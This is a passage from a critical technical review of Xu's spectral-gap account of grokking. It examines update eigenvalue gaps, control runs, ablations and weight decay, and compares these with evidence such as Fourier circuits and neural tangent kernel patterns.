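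Xu reports the same sequence of events in all 12 single-task runs. Xu's explanation is that when two singular values are nearly equal, their directions can rotate, so different batches push the network's internal representation different ways and the order of the batches starts to matter. Once one value is clearly larger, the representation settles and the network generalises.

This sequence is the closest of the measurements to Xu's account. Two directions are hard to tell apart, one separates, and test accuracy, which stays near chance until then, rises soon afterwards. But the gap is in a weight matrix, and Xu's account is about updates. The gap is also fairly small: at its narrowest it was between 0.002 and 0.02, and it then widened 15 to 25 times, to between 0.03 and 0.5. For comparison, the bracket network's query matrix has the same dimensions, and its top two singular values are about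 0.03 apart before training.

The order also changes with the task. On brackets and SCAN, the defect rises first, then the disagreement between the query and key matrices peaks or pauses, and then the network groks. The second–third gap in the query matrix shrinks and the first value separates from the others only after that. Xu says this revises the order found in modular arithmetic. Because the separation follows generalisation on two of the three tasks, it can't be the general cause of generalisation, at least in this matrix.

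The rise in the defect is a more reliable early sign. In the 12 single-task runs, it began 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. Xu calls it necessary but not sufficient, because the defect also grew 30- to 50-fold on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, which never grokked. In the runs that did grok, it grew at least 500-fold, but Xu could tell the two groups apart only in retrospect. The rise may not be necessary either, since one SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without the detector finding one.

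In all three runs on brackets, the rise came at step 200 and the disagreement between the query and key matrices peaked at step 600, although the runs reached 95 per cent at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000. On SCAN, the disagreement peaked at step 1,500 in every run. Checkpoints were 200 to 500 steps apart, so small differences in timing could have gone unnoticed. Even so, an event that happens at the same time whether the network groks early or late is of little use for predicting when it will grok.

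Xu finds that the warning time, from the rise in the defect to grokking, grows faster than the time to grok, with an exponent of 1.27 in modular arithmetic. This pattern would also appear if the defect always rose at the same step. If that were step 500, a run that grokked at step 1,000 would have 500 steps of warning, and one that grokked at step 10,000 would have 9,500. The second run would take 10 times as long to grok but have 19 times as much warning.

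The defect can also grow without any change in curvature. Suppose everything in the one-parameter example were ten times smaller, so that the parameter starts at 0.8 and the batches pull it towards 0 and 1. The curvature is unchanged, but the endpoints now differ by 0.25 and the first steps have lengths 0.4 and 0.1, so D is 6.25 instead of 0.625. A network that has memorised its training data has small gradients, which by themselves raise D. Curvature often falls along with the gradients, which lowers D. Part of the measured growth may therefore come from shrinking gradients rather than increasing curvature.

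### A gap that depends on scale

The gap Xu tracks in the updates has a similar problem. Like any difference between strengths, σ₂² − σ₃² falls when the network slows down, and squaring makes the fall steeper. If every strength falls 6.3-fold, the gap falls 40-fold (6.3² ≈ 40), even though the spectrum keeps the same shape. The directions would be just as stable, because the changes in the Gram matrix from one window to the next would also shrink 40-fold.

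Here are three ways for strengths that start at 12, 10 and 4 to produce a 40-fold fall:

| What happens | Three largest strengths | σ₂² − σ₃² | σ₂ ÷ σ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12, 10, 4 | 84 | 2.5 |
| All movement slows down | 1.90, 1.58, 0.63 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| The second direction weakens until it nearly matches the third | 12, 4.25, 4 | 2.1 | 1.06 |
| The second weakens and the third almost disappears | 12, 1.45, 0.05 | 2.1 | 29 |

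Measured by the ratio, the gap stays the same in the first case, closes in the second and widens greatly in the third. The 40-fold fall is consistent with all three cases.

Xu's papers interpret the fall in the gap differently. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* describes the second eigenvalue approaching the third, which leaves their directions unstable. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* describes the updates collapsing onto a single direction. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* says that a declining gap means the top two eigenvalues are separating from the rest. This contradicts the definition of the gap, because a smaller difference between the second and third eigenvalues brings the top two closer to the rest. The claim could still be true of the ratio, as in the last row of the table, but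 in that case the paper should report the ratio.

Some evidence suggests that the scale of the updates affects the gap. Xu notes that in the SCAN network that only memorised, updates along the leading direction had shrunk to almost nothing. The other directions are weaker still, so the gap between the second and third eigenvalues must also have shrunk, whatever the shape of the spectrum. In the arithmetic networks without weight decay, however, the gap stayed above 13 throughout training. A slowdown could explain this difference only if the networks that grokked slowed down while those that only memorised kept moving. Reporting the total length of the updates beside each gap would show whether this happened.

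### What the controls control for

The abstract of Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics* claims that gap changes precede every grokking event, and cites the paper's headline result, 24 out of 24 against 1 out of 24, as support. In the body of the paper, however, these figures are counts of the runs that grokked, which were all 24 with weight decay and only 1 of 24 without it. The counts would be the same if weight decay caused grokking and the gap played no part.

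The result changes if we count gaps instead. The 24 controls are 12 single-task runs, 6 multi-task runs, and 6 runs on brackets and SCAN. Xu says the gap also declines in the brackets and SCAN controls, but gradually. At least six controls therefore show some decline, so the contrast with networks that grok depends on how sharp a decline must be to count, and Xu gives no figure for this. A network that never groks also has no grokking step, so the researcher has to choose when to compare its gap with the earlier peak.

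A different set of 24 controls is more useful, because six of them have weight decay. Xu counts declines in modular arithmetic as follows:

| Runs | Number | Runs with a large decline | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operations that grok, with weight decay | 12 | 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four, without weight decay | 12 | 0 | 1.2-fold |
| a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, with weight decay | 6 | 1 | 1.5-fold |
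| The same two, without weight decay | 6 | 0 | 1.1-fold |

The six networks in the third row had the same architecture, learning rate and weight decay as the ones that grokked, but their gap barely shrank on average. Weight decay is therefore not enough to produce the decline. Xu also reports that their early updates had a ratio of about 3.4 at the gap position, close to that of networks without weight decay and far above the 1.4 of the networks that went on to grok.

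These controls still differ from the others in the task itself. They may also have partly generalised, since their test accuracy could be as high as 78 per cent, far above the roughly 1 per cent expected from guessing. If one of them came close to 78 per cent, it generalised to most unseen pairs without the decline.

The papers differ on the single exception. In the table above, it occurs with weight decay, on an operation that doesn't grok. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, it is a run on a² + b² without weight decay, which grokked late. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* says that the two operations that don't grok showed no decline under weight decay. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* reports that 0 of 24 controls grokked, so it has no exception.

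The arithmetic favours the run on a² + b². The smallest decline among the grokking runs was 15-fold. If one of the six runs had declined that much, the mean of the six would be at least 2.5, but the table gives 1.5.

That reading is also more favourable to Xu. It would mean that none of the six controls with weight decay showed the decline, while the one network that grokked without weight decay did. Across the 36 single-task runs, the decline would then appear in all 13 that grokked and none of the 23 that didn't, which weight decay alone can't explain. I would give this pattern more weight than the headline result, although much of it depends on one unusual run. It shows that the decline accompanies grokking on these tasks, but the same pattern would appear if updates simply slowed as the network settled into a general solution.

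### A later test in a simpler network

All of these measurements come from Xu, and searches in December 2026 found no replication by another group. The closest to one is Xu's own test in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), which uses a network with a single hidden layer, simple enough for theorists to analyse. The network has 2,048 hidden units, each of which squares its input, and it learns addition modulo 71 from 40 per cent of the pairs. Xu trained it from 15 seeds with a weight decay of 0.0002 and from the same 15 with none, and used a window of 20 updates.

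With weight decay, the network memorised its training data by epoch 25. Its test accuracy passed 50 per cent at about epoch 102 and 99 per cent at about epoch 139. The table shows the update Gram matrix for one seed.

| Epoch | Second eigenvalue | Third eigenvalue | Difference | Ratio | Ratio without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.027 | 0.43 | 17 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 27 | 20 |
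| 175 | 0.0059 | 0.00014 | 0.0058 | 43 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.0044 | 0.00002 | 0.0044 | 212 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 0.0026 | 0.0000084 | 0.0026 | 310 | 1.5 |

Between epochs 100 and 300, the gap shrank 200-fold when measured as a difference but grew 11-fold when measured as a ratio. Xu treated the fall in the difference as the sign of grokking in the transformer papers, but here uses the rise in the ratio.

Neither measure fits the account well. At epoch 100, before most of the rise in test accuracy, the eigenvalue ratio was already 27. The second direction was therefore about five times as strong as the third, so the top two were well separated from the rest during the delay. The large jump in the ratio came between epochs 175 and 200, after the network had generalised. In all 15 runs with weight decay, Xu's detector registered the opening, typically 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99 per cent.

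The lag in any window of past updates doesn't explain the late jump. The window ending at epoch 175 contains only updates made after the network reached 99 per cent, and its ratio was still only 43.

Late in training, the ratio was 229 times as large with weight decay as without it, and the detector found no opening in any control. But at epoch 100 the two networks had similar ratios, 27 and 20. The control's ratio then fell to about 1 as its largest eigenvalue dropped from 4.9 to less than 0.001, and Xu describes what was left as numerical noise. Part of the late difference therefore arises because the control's weights had stopped changing while the other network's had not.

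The strongest evidence against the account comes from changing the hidden units. Xu replaced the square with ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network still grokked, reaching 99 per cent at about epoch 530, but the detector found no gap opening between the second and third eigenvalues in any of the 15 runs. The first eigenvalue was far above the others throughout, and the rest were close together.

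According to Xu, the difference arises because squaring units store what they learn in a few directions, while ReLU units spread it out. Xu also tested Tian's theorem that similar hidden units push each other apart during this stage of learning. The prediction held for 98.5 per cent of the tested pairs of units with squaring and for all of them with ReLU. The hidden units were therefore being reorganised in both networks, but the effect was visible in the spectrum of only one.

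The result also depends on the length of the window. With windows of 20 or 30 updates, the detector was right in every run that Xu checked. With 10, it detected an opening in all three controls but in only one of three networks that grokked. Most of the transformer measurements used windows of 3, 5 or 10 updates. The signal being measured was different, and each update covered many training steps, so the same failure might not occur there. But the detector's failure with the shorter window is a reason to repeat those measurements with several window lengths.

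The size of the gap also varies widely. When Xu trained the squaring network for 600 epochs at several strengths of weight decay, every run at the four highest settings grokked. The typical late ratios at those settings were 1,949, 14.3, 6.8 and 20.4, in order of increasing weight decay. The setting that gave 6.8 gave a ratio of about 300 in the main experiment, which ran for 400 epochs. Either the gap narrows again with more training or the ratio depends heavily on when it is measured.

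## What the leading update directions do in the network

A gap shows how strongly a network is moving along a direction, but not what that movement changes. To find out whether a direction generalises, we have to look at how the network responds when its weights move along it.

### From a direction to a pattern over inputs

Xu gives a direction a meaning in three steps, using the transformers that learn arithmetic modulo 97:

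1. Move the attention weights along the direction by a small amount, 0.5 per cent of their total length.
2. For every input pair, record the squared size of the change in the network's internal signal.
3. Average this over all pairs with the same answer, arrange the 97 averages around a clock, and take a Fourier transform, which splits the pattern into waves.

A wave of frequency 26 rises and falls 26 times in one trip around the clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* found that grokked networks use waves to do modular addition, so waves are a natural choice. Xu's concentration score is the share of the variation in the strongest wave.

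There are 48 possible frequencies, so Xu uses 1/48, or 0.021, as the baseline. That is too low, because the score is always based on the strongest wave. If the averages were independent random numbers, the strongest wave would account for about 0.09 of the variation on average, and more than 0.14 in about one case in twenty.

| Task | Order of the answers on the clock | Strongest frequencies, top three directions | Concentration |
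|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | numerical | 26, 26, 25 | 0.33, 0.16, 0.40 |
| Multiplication | numerical | 5, 19, 38 | at most 0.11 |
| Multiplication | by discrete logarithm | 29, 29, 29 | up to 0.32 |
| Subtraction | numerical | 16, 6, 32 | about 0.16 |
| a² + b² | five orders tried | no dominant one | 0.10–0.15 |

The discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The powers of 5 modulo 97 run through every number from 1 to 96, and the logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it. So 5 has logarithm 1, 25 has logarithm 2, and their product, 125 or 28 modulo 97, has logarithm 3. Apart from pairs with a zero, using the logarithm keeps the same groups of inputs and only changes their order on the clock. Yet the concentration for the strongest direction rose from 0.054 to 0.32. Using the logarithmic order for addition cut the concentration to between a fifth and a third of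 its value.

Addition and multiplication therefore show a real pattern. Subtraction scores barely above noise, and its leading directions score no higher than the weaker ones, which Xu reports as a negative result. The scores for a² + b² are about the same as noise.

Xu suggests that the network builds a² + b² out of addition and multiplication, since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab. As evidence, Xu uses addition waves and multiplication waves to predict the change in the internal signal, then adds products of the two as predictors. For a² + b², the products raise the share of the variation explained from about 0.04 to 0.16. Xu says that the products help this task specifically, but they also raise the share by about 0.1 for addition and multiplication.

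A network trained on all three operations at once shows a stronger sign of reuse. Frequency 26, the addition frequency, accounted for 0.20 of its a² + b² pattern, compared with 0.09 in a network trained on a² + b² alone.

Even the clear patterns may reflect the network more than the direction. If a network computes with a particular wave, disturbing it in almost any way could produce a pattern at that frequency. In the addition network, the fifth direction also peaked at frequency 26, and the fourth had a higher concentration than the second. Xu compares the leading directions with weaker ones and with the even baseline, but comparing them with random directions would be more important here.

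### Attention heads and sparse autoencoders

Xu also looked for these directions in the units that interpretability research usually studies, but did not find them there. An attention head is one of several parallel units that move information between positions in the input. None of this network's eight heads held much more than an even share of a leading direction (0.14, compared with 0.125 for an even split). Moving along a direction changed about 40 of the internal signal's 128 dimensions.

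A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the internal signal as a short list of active features, chosen here from 512. Xu compared the 20 features that each direction affected most. The overlap between two leading directions, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, was between 0.25 and 0.60. For random directions, the average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.83, depending on the task.

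Xu concludes that the directions' structure lies in which inputs they affect, and that using these tools means looking for it in the wrong place. But a direction that scaled all the weights by the same factor would also be spread evenly over the heads and would not correspond to any particular feature.

### Were the directions there before grokking?

The wave patterns cannot show that a generalising direction is present during the delay, because Xu computed the plotted spectra from networks that had already grokked, using one random seed. Xu also reported one value from the transition.

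In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, Xu (2026) measures update directions before grokking. Xu nudges the weights along a direction and records the squared change in how strongly the network's score for the correct answer depends on each part of the input. Xu then divides this by the corresponding value for a random direction.

| Task | Highest ratio, before grokking | Ratio at the end of training |
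|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Subtraction | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Multiplication | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Before test accuracy rises, the leading directions affect the computation more than random ones do. The effect is modest, because a squared ratio of 9 means a change three times as large. In a network learning four operations at once, the ratio never exceeded 0.9, although the network grokked all four.

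A high ratio also does not show that a direction generalises. A memorising direction could have an equally high ratio, because storing one more training example also changes how the network uses its input.

Xu then repeated the analysis with loss gradients instead of updates. The highest ratios rose to between 100 and 330, and in the addition network the ratio was already about 61 at step 2,000, before the network generalised. Xu warns that part of this is almost automatic, because the gradient and the measured dependence come from the same derivatives. Xu still concludes that gradients are the right thing to analyse, because AdamW's updates also reflect earlier gradients, a separate rescaling of each parameter, and weight decay. This differs substantially from the previous month's account, which defines the gap in the updates.

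The decomposition test described earlier comes closer to what the account needs, because it uses the training and validation gradients along each update direction. The test covers nine points, starting at step 8,000. If Xu ran it on the three-operation network whose first operation reached 90 per cent at step 17,900, several of those points fall within the delay. If the product of the two gradients along a direction was positive at those points, that would be direct evidence for the first claim. Xu reports how well the formula ranked the directions, but not the signs of the products.

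### Removing leading directions during training

If movement along a leading direction causes generalisation, blocking that movement should delay grokking. Xu tested this on addition by restricting the gradient for the attention weights at every step, while the other weights trained normally.

| Gradient for the attention weights | Mean steps to grok, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,358 |
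| Three leading directions removed | 3,300 |
| Three random directions removed | 3,358 |
| Only the three leading directions kept | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions kept | 1,425 |

Removing the leading directions made no difference. Keeping only three directions, whether leading or random, more than halved the time to grokking. Xu concludes that the leading directions are useful for diagnosis but do not cause grokking.

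An even simpler reason may be that the network hardly needs to train its attention weights on this task. In another version of the experiment, Xu restricted the whole update, including weight decay, to three random directions redrawn at every step. Three random directions in a space of 131,072 dimensions hold about half a per cent of an update's length, so the attention weights must have stayed almost frozen. The network still grokked, after 1,467 steps on average. A gap in the updates of other weights could still matter, but Xu's gap measurements in the grokking transformers use attention weights alone.

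### The gradient part and the weight-decay part

On the bracket task and SCAN, Xu measured how much the gradient and weight-decay (−ηωθ) parts of AdamW's update each contribute along the leading direction.

| Gradient's share of the movement along the leading direction | Before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

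Xu describes a two-phase life cycle in which the network first learns through gradient updates along the leading direction, and weight decay then compresses the weights along it. The SCAN results fit this well, but on the bracket task the gradient's share returns to 87 per cent, so weight decay dominates only temporarily.

At grokking, the gradient and weight decay push the same way along the leading direction, and Xu calls this alignment the signature of the transition. It appeared in every run that grokked and in none of the controls, but the controls had no weight decay, so they could not have shown it.

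The large fall in the gradient's share could also mean that a different direction has become the strongest by the time of grokking, as happens in an avoided crossing. Xu's figures describe whichever direction is strongest at the time.

### Removing a direction and moving along it

Xu next removed the top two directions from the attention weights of trained bracket networks by setting the weights' component along each direction to zero. Accuracy fell by between 0.26 and 0.62, depending on the stage of training. Removing two random directions changed accuracy by less than 0.0001 in each of 20 trials. On SCAN, removing the leading directions lowered accuracy by 0.49 in a grokked network and by only 0.03 in a memorising one.

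However, small moves along the leading direction had almost no effect. In the grokked bracket network, they changed the loss by about 0.00005. Xu calls this a paradox and explains it by saying that the network depends on the direction's orientation but not on how far the weights move along it.

Removing a direction from the weights also moves them along that direction, but much further than a small nudge does. If the weights are (3, 4), removing the horizontal direction moves them 3 units, to (0, 4), while a nudge of 0.5 per cent of their length moves them 0.025 units. Removal moves them 120 times as far, so it can be harmful even though the nudge is harmless.

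The distance is so large for the leading direction because of weight decay, which can move the network far only where the weights are large. If the update consisted only of weight decay, the leading direction would be exactly parallel to the weights.

The gradient can cancel part of the weight decay, so the alignment is only partial. With weights (3, 4), decay pushes in the direction (−3, −4). If the gradient cancels the vertical part, the weights move straight left. All the movement along the leading direction then comes from weight decay, even though that direction is 53 degrees away from the line of the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. It shows that, when weight decay is very small, a network first fits its training data and then drifts slowly through solutions that fit equally well, while its weights shrink.

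Xu's published numbers suggest that the bracket network's weights had a component of roughly 4 or 5 along the leading direction, compared with a length of about 15 for all the weights after grokking. This estimate uses the direction's strength of 2.3 over five updates. It assumes that the updates were 200 steps apart with a learning rate of 0.001, as in Xu's other bracket runs, and that weight decay supplied most of the movement. Two random directions would hold about 0.4 per cent of the attention weights' length, or at most 0.06. The random control therefore removes far less weight, so it does not rule out an effect of weight size, although Xu says it does because it removes the same number of dimensions.

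The same numbers explain why the nudges were harmless. Xu measured a curvature of 0.078 along the leading direction. This curvature alone raises the loss by about ½ × 0.078 × d² for a move of length d. A move of 0.036 gives the observed 0.00005, while a move of 4 or 5 gives between 0.6 and 1, a serious loss of performance. The second figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the formula is reliable only for small moves. Still, an ordinary shallow valley in the loss is enough to produce both results.

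Two further findings fit this explanation. The memorising SCAN network had trained without weight decay, so its leading direction need not have followed the weights, and removing it reduced accuracy only slightly, though a network that fails on unseen commands also has less accuracy to lose. Xu found that the rank correlation between a direction's strength and its importance was about 0 during the transition but 0.98 after training had converged. Once weight decay dominates, the strong directions are the ones along which the weights are large, so removing them does the most damage.

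Moving along the weights can also leave a network's answers unchanged because, in some networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the output scores, so the highest score stays highest. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) finds that scaling up the weights of such a network after it has fit its training data lowers the training loss by making the network more confident. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, likewise treats larger weights as a way of raising the output scores. Xu's directions cover only attention weights, so the rescaling is not exact there. Rescaling also would not explain why the gradient and weight decay push the same way at grokking.

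The ablation therefore does not show that the leading direction carries the general solution, though it may. A fair control would have to remove a component of the same length from the weights along other directions.

Xu also measured how far the directions turn, which the stability coefficients in the language models did not measure. In the grokked bracket network, the first direction turned by 18 degrees per window and the third by 52. In SCAN, the first turned by only 8 degrees. These results support the link between separation and stability, although a direction that follows the weights would also turn slowly, since the weights change little from one window to the next.

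### Curvature and the weight-decay condition

On SCAN, as on brackets, the measured curvatures are on the wrong sides of Xu's condition that weight decay, here 1, must lie below the generalising curvature and above the memorising one:

| Task | Leading direction, grokked network | Highest weaker direction, memorising network |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.078 | 1.84 |
| SCAN | 0.001 | 1.83 |

These curvatures leave out AdamW's rescaling, which the condition includes. If the gradients' typical recent size were 0.01, rescaling would make the effective curvature 100 times larger. The leading direction in the bracket network would then have an effective curvature of 7.8 and meet its half of the condition.

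But the same factor would raise the memorising curvature to 184, and the other half would fail. For both halves to hold, AdamW would have to amplify curvature at least 24 times more in the grokked bracket network than in the memorising one, and about 1,800 times more on SCAN. The opposite is more likely, because a memorising network without weight decay has almost no loss left, so its gradients are small and AdamW amplifies them more.

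This test is also indirect because the condition concerns two directions competing in one network during the delay, while Xu's figures come from separate networks, one that had already grokked and one trained without weight decay. Measurements can change a great deal after grokking. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, a measure of how many directions it uses, in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. The effective rank at the grokking step was three to five times its final value, and it took at least another 10,000 steps to settle.

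The leading direction may also differ from the generalising one. If weight decay is moving the network through a valley of equally good solutions, the leading direction should be flat, whatever the curvature along the direction that first produced generalisation. In that case, the low measured values of 0.078 and 0.001 neither refute nor support the condition.

### Switching off weight decay after grokking

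The grokked bracket network that could do without weight decay also shows what weight decay does to the weights and the internal signal. Xu continued its training at four settings:

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Length of the weights | Depth readable by a linear formula (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 | 0.90 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.71 |

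The last column gives the share of the variation in bracket depth that a linear formula can recover from the network's internal signal. Without weight decay, the weights grew to more than two and a half times their usual length and the formula recovered more of the variation, but accuracy hardly changed. A small nonlinear network could read the depth almost perfectly at every setting, so weight decay changes how the main network stores depth without removing it.

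Xu concludes that weight decay drives the compression after grokking, and also holds that it maintains the gap during that period. If the gap closed when weight decay stopped in these runs, the network kept its general solution without a gap. Xu reports accuracy and weight length for these runs but not the gap, so that possibility is untested.

The result also applies only to the training period the runs covered. Prakash and Martin trained networks far past grokking and found that test accuracy can fall back to chance while training accuracy stays perfect.

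## Signs of general structure before test accuracy rises

Xu's measurements don't show whether a network's updates contain a generalising direction during the delay. Other researchers have looked for early signs of the general solution in the scores a network gives to possible answers, its neural tangent kernel, and its internal representation of the inputs. On most of the tasks they studied, some general structure appears before test accuracy rises. But that structure may be weak, or strong but hidden by what the network has memorised, and neither case is quite what Xu's account requires.

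### Absent, weak or masked

A network that adds modulo 113 gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers and picks the highest. For an unseen pair, suppose that the general part of the network raises the score of the right answer, while the memorised part raises the score of a wrong one. The network then answers wrongly in all three of these situations:

| General structure during the delay | Score of the right answer | Score of a wrong answer | Loss after removing the memorised part |
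|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 1 | 4.73 |
| Weak and growing | 0.5 | 1 | 4.23 |
| At full strength but masked | 5 | 6 | 0.56 |

The last column gives the usual loss for such networks, assuming all the other answers score 0. A network that treats all 113 answers as equally likely has a loss of 4.73.

Removing the memorised part gives the right answer the highest score in both the second and third rows, so accuracy after removal doesn't distinguish weak structure from masked structure. Loss can distinguish them because it depends on how far the right answer's score is above the others.

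If the general structure is weak, it has to grow before the network generalises, but if it is only masked, the memorised part just needs to shrink. Either change could be gradual and still cause an abrupt rise in test accuracy. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen with growth. The network's answer becomes correct only when the right answer's score overtakes the highest wrong score, and many unseen pairs can reach that point at about the same time, even if no spectral gap opens.

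### The Fourier circuit for modular addition

The best-known evidence of hidden progress comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the input pairs and used that whole training set at every step, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) is a single step.

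The network turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Its middle layers combine the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. The network then adds to the score of each possible answer c an amount proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score very close to 1. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score 1.4.

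Nanda and colleagues checked that the network really depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of them from the scores of the trained network raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. They then turned the same operations into two measures that they could follow through training:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the scores, so it measures how well the general circuit does alone.
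- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and uses the training pairs, so it measures how well the network does from memory.

| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | levels off | keeps falling | falls suddenly |

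During circuit formation, the network comes to rely on the general circuit even for pairs it has memorised, so removing the circuit does more and more damage. The restricted loss falls while the test loss does not, so the rest of the network must be masking the circuit's progress. But the restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit was not yet at full strength when the network generalised. The structure was therefore present for most of the delay, both growing and masked.

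Later papers emphasise the masking more. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general algorithm as "heavily hampered by 'noise' from the memorized algorithm" until cleanup. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks and concludes that weight decay prunes the frequencies the solution doesn't need, leaving a clean version of a pattern that was already there.

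Both measures require the five frequencies, which are known only once the network has finished training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the network will generalise.

### Tasks with less warning

In sparse parity, the input is a string of values that are each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them at fixed positions that the network must discover. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) uses strings of 40 values, three of which matter, and trains a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 strings. As the network groks, a few hidden units grow rapidly and come to determine its predictions, while the others slowly shrink. This looks like weak structure that grows, and much of the growth comes late.

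Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks on an even simpler task, deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. In their example run, the network fit its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. By this measure, the general structure was absent for nearly all of the delay.

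The network's response to changes in weight decay shifted during the delay. At 331 points, Lin and Wang copied the full state of training, briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and trained each copy until it generalised. Before about epoch 5,000, these brief changes affected the time of generalisation with no consistent pattern. Starting between about epochs 5,000 and 5,500, stronger increases reliably made generalisation happen earlier and stronger decreases made it happen later, although test accuracy was still at chance. The overall size of the weights in these networks stayed within about 4 per cent of its value when they first fit the training data, so a slow drift in size does not explain the new pattern.

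Later pulses were also less likely to change which solution the network reached. A region of high test loss often separated the solution reached after an early pulse from that of the undisturbed network, whereas after a late pulse the loss usually stayed low along a straight line between the two solutions.

So the network had largely settled on a solution thousands of epochs before restricted loss began to fall. This is evidence of a path towards generalisation, but not of a generalising direction. Moving along a generalising direction lowers the loss on unseen data by definition, but a network can move far along a path towards generalisation before that loss falls.

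### Patterns in the neural tangent kernel

Each eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel measures how quickly training fits a particular pattern across the examples, so the eigenvalues for patterns that follow the real rule should grow as the general solution forms.

Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, found that the strongest patterns had little to do with the relevant inputs while the network was overfitting, and became concentrated on those inputs at about the time generalisation began. This rules out masking by a kernel that already ranks the right patterns first. The general structure could still have been absent during overfitting, or present but too weak to rank among the strongest patterns.

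It could also fit a pattern that is strong but not separated from others, because patterns of nearly equal strength can mix, just as update directions do. If a general pattern and a memorised one both have strength 10, even a slight coupling makes each eigenvector an equal mixture of the two, so neither eigenvector matches the general pattern well.

A fixed pattern avoids this problem. If K is the kernel and u is a pattern of length 1 chosen in advance, its strength is

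Λ = uᵀKu

This gives 10 in the example, however much the eigenvectors mix. Pracher and colleagues use this quantity in their theory of modular addition, where the fixed patterns are waves in a + b. The share of a pattern that appears in the network's output is Λ/(Λ + 2λ), where λ is a suitably scaled weight decay. With λ = 1, the share rises smoothly from a half at Λ = 2 to nine tenths at Λ = 18. In their simple network without bias terms, this wave structure kept developing in the kernel after training accuracy had reached its maximum, which supports the weak-and-growing reading.

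*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) reports similar growth in a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 29 from 70 per cent of the pairs. At the end of training, the kernel's spectrum had two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, each followed by a sharp drop. The first block matched waves in a and b separately, and the second matched waves in a + b and a − b. The second block's overlap with the a + b waves was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

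The general solution needs the waves in a + b. Their overlap with the second block started small and rose smoothly until the end of the transition, which ran from about epoch 75 to 100. It rose fastest near the beginning of that period. Because Lin measured the overlap at fixed positions in the list, a low early value could mean that the waves were weak or mixed with patterns at other positions.

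The first block overlapped with the waves in a and b before training began, simply because of how the kernel is built. A network can therefore contain some parts of its later solution without having learned anything.

Changes in the kernel as a whole are harder to interpret. Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found that on image classification tasks the kernel moved away from its initial state well before test performance improved. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, give the distance between two kernels as

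1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Doubling every entry of a kernel leaves this distance at zero, so it registers only changes in shape.

The result counts against a strict version of the theory in *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, in which the network's features barely change until late in the delay. But memorising examples can also change the kernel's shape, so its early change does not show that general structure is present.

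### Representations and the readout

In the same image experiments, the geometry of the network's representations suggests the opposite. Zheng and colleagues tracked manifold capacity, which measures how easily a linear rule can separate the representations of different classes. It rose rapidly at the same time as grokking, but did not jump when the network generalised without a delay. By this measure, the useful structure was absent or very weak until the network generalised.

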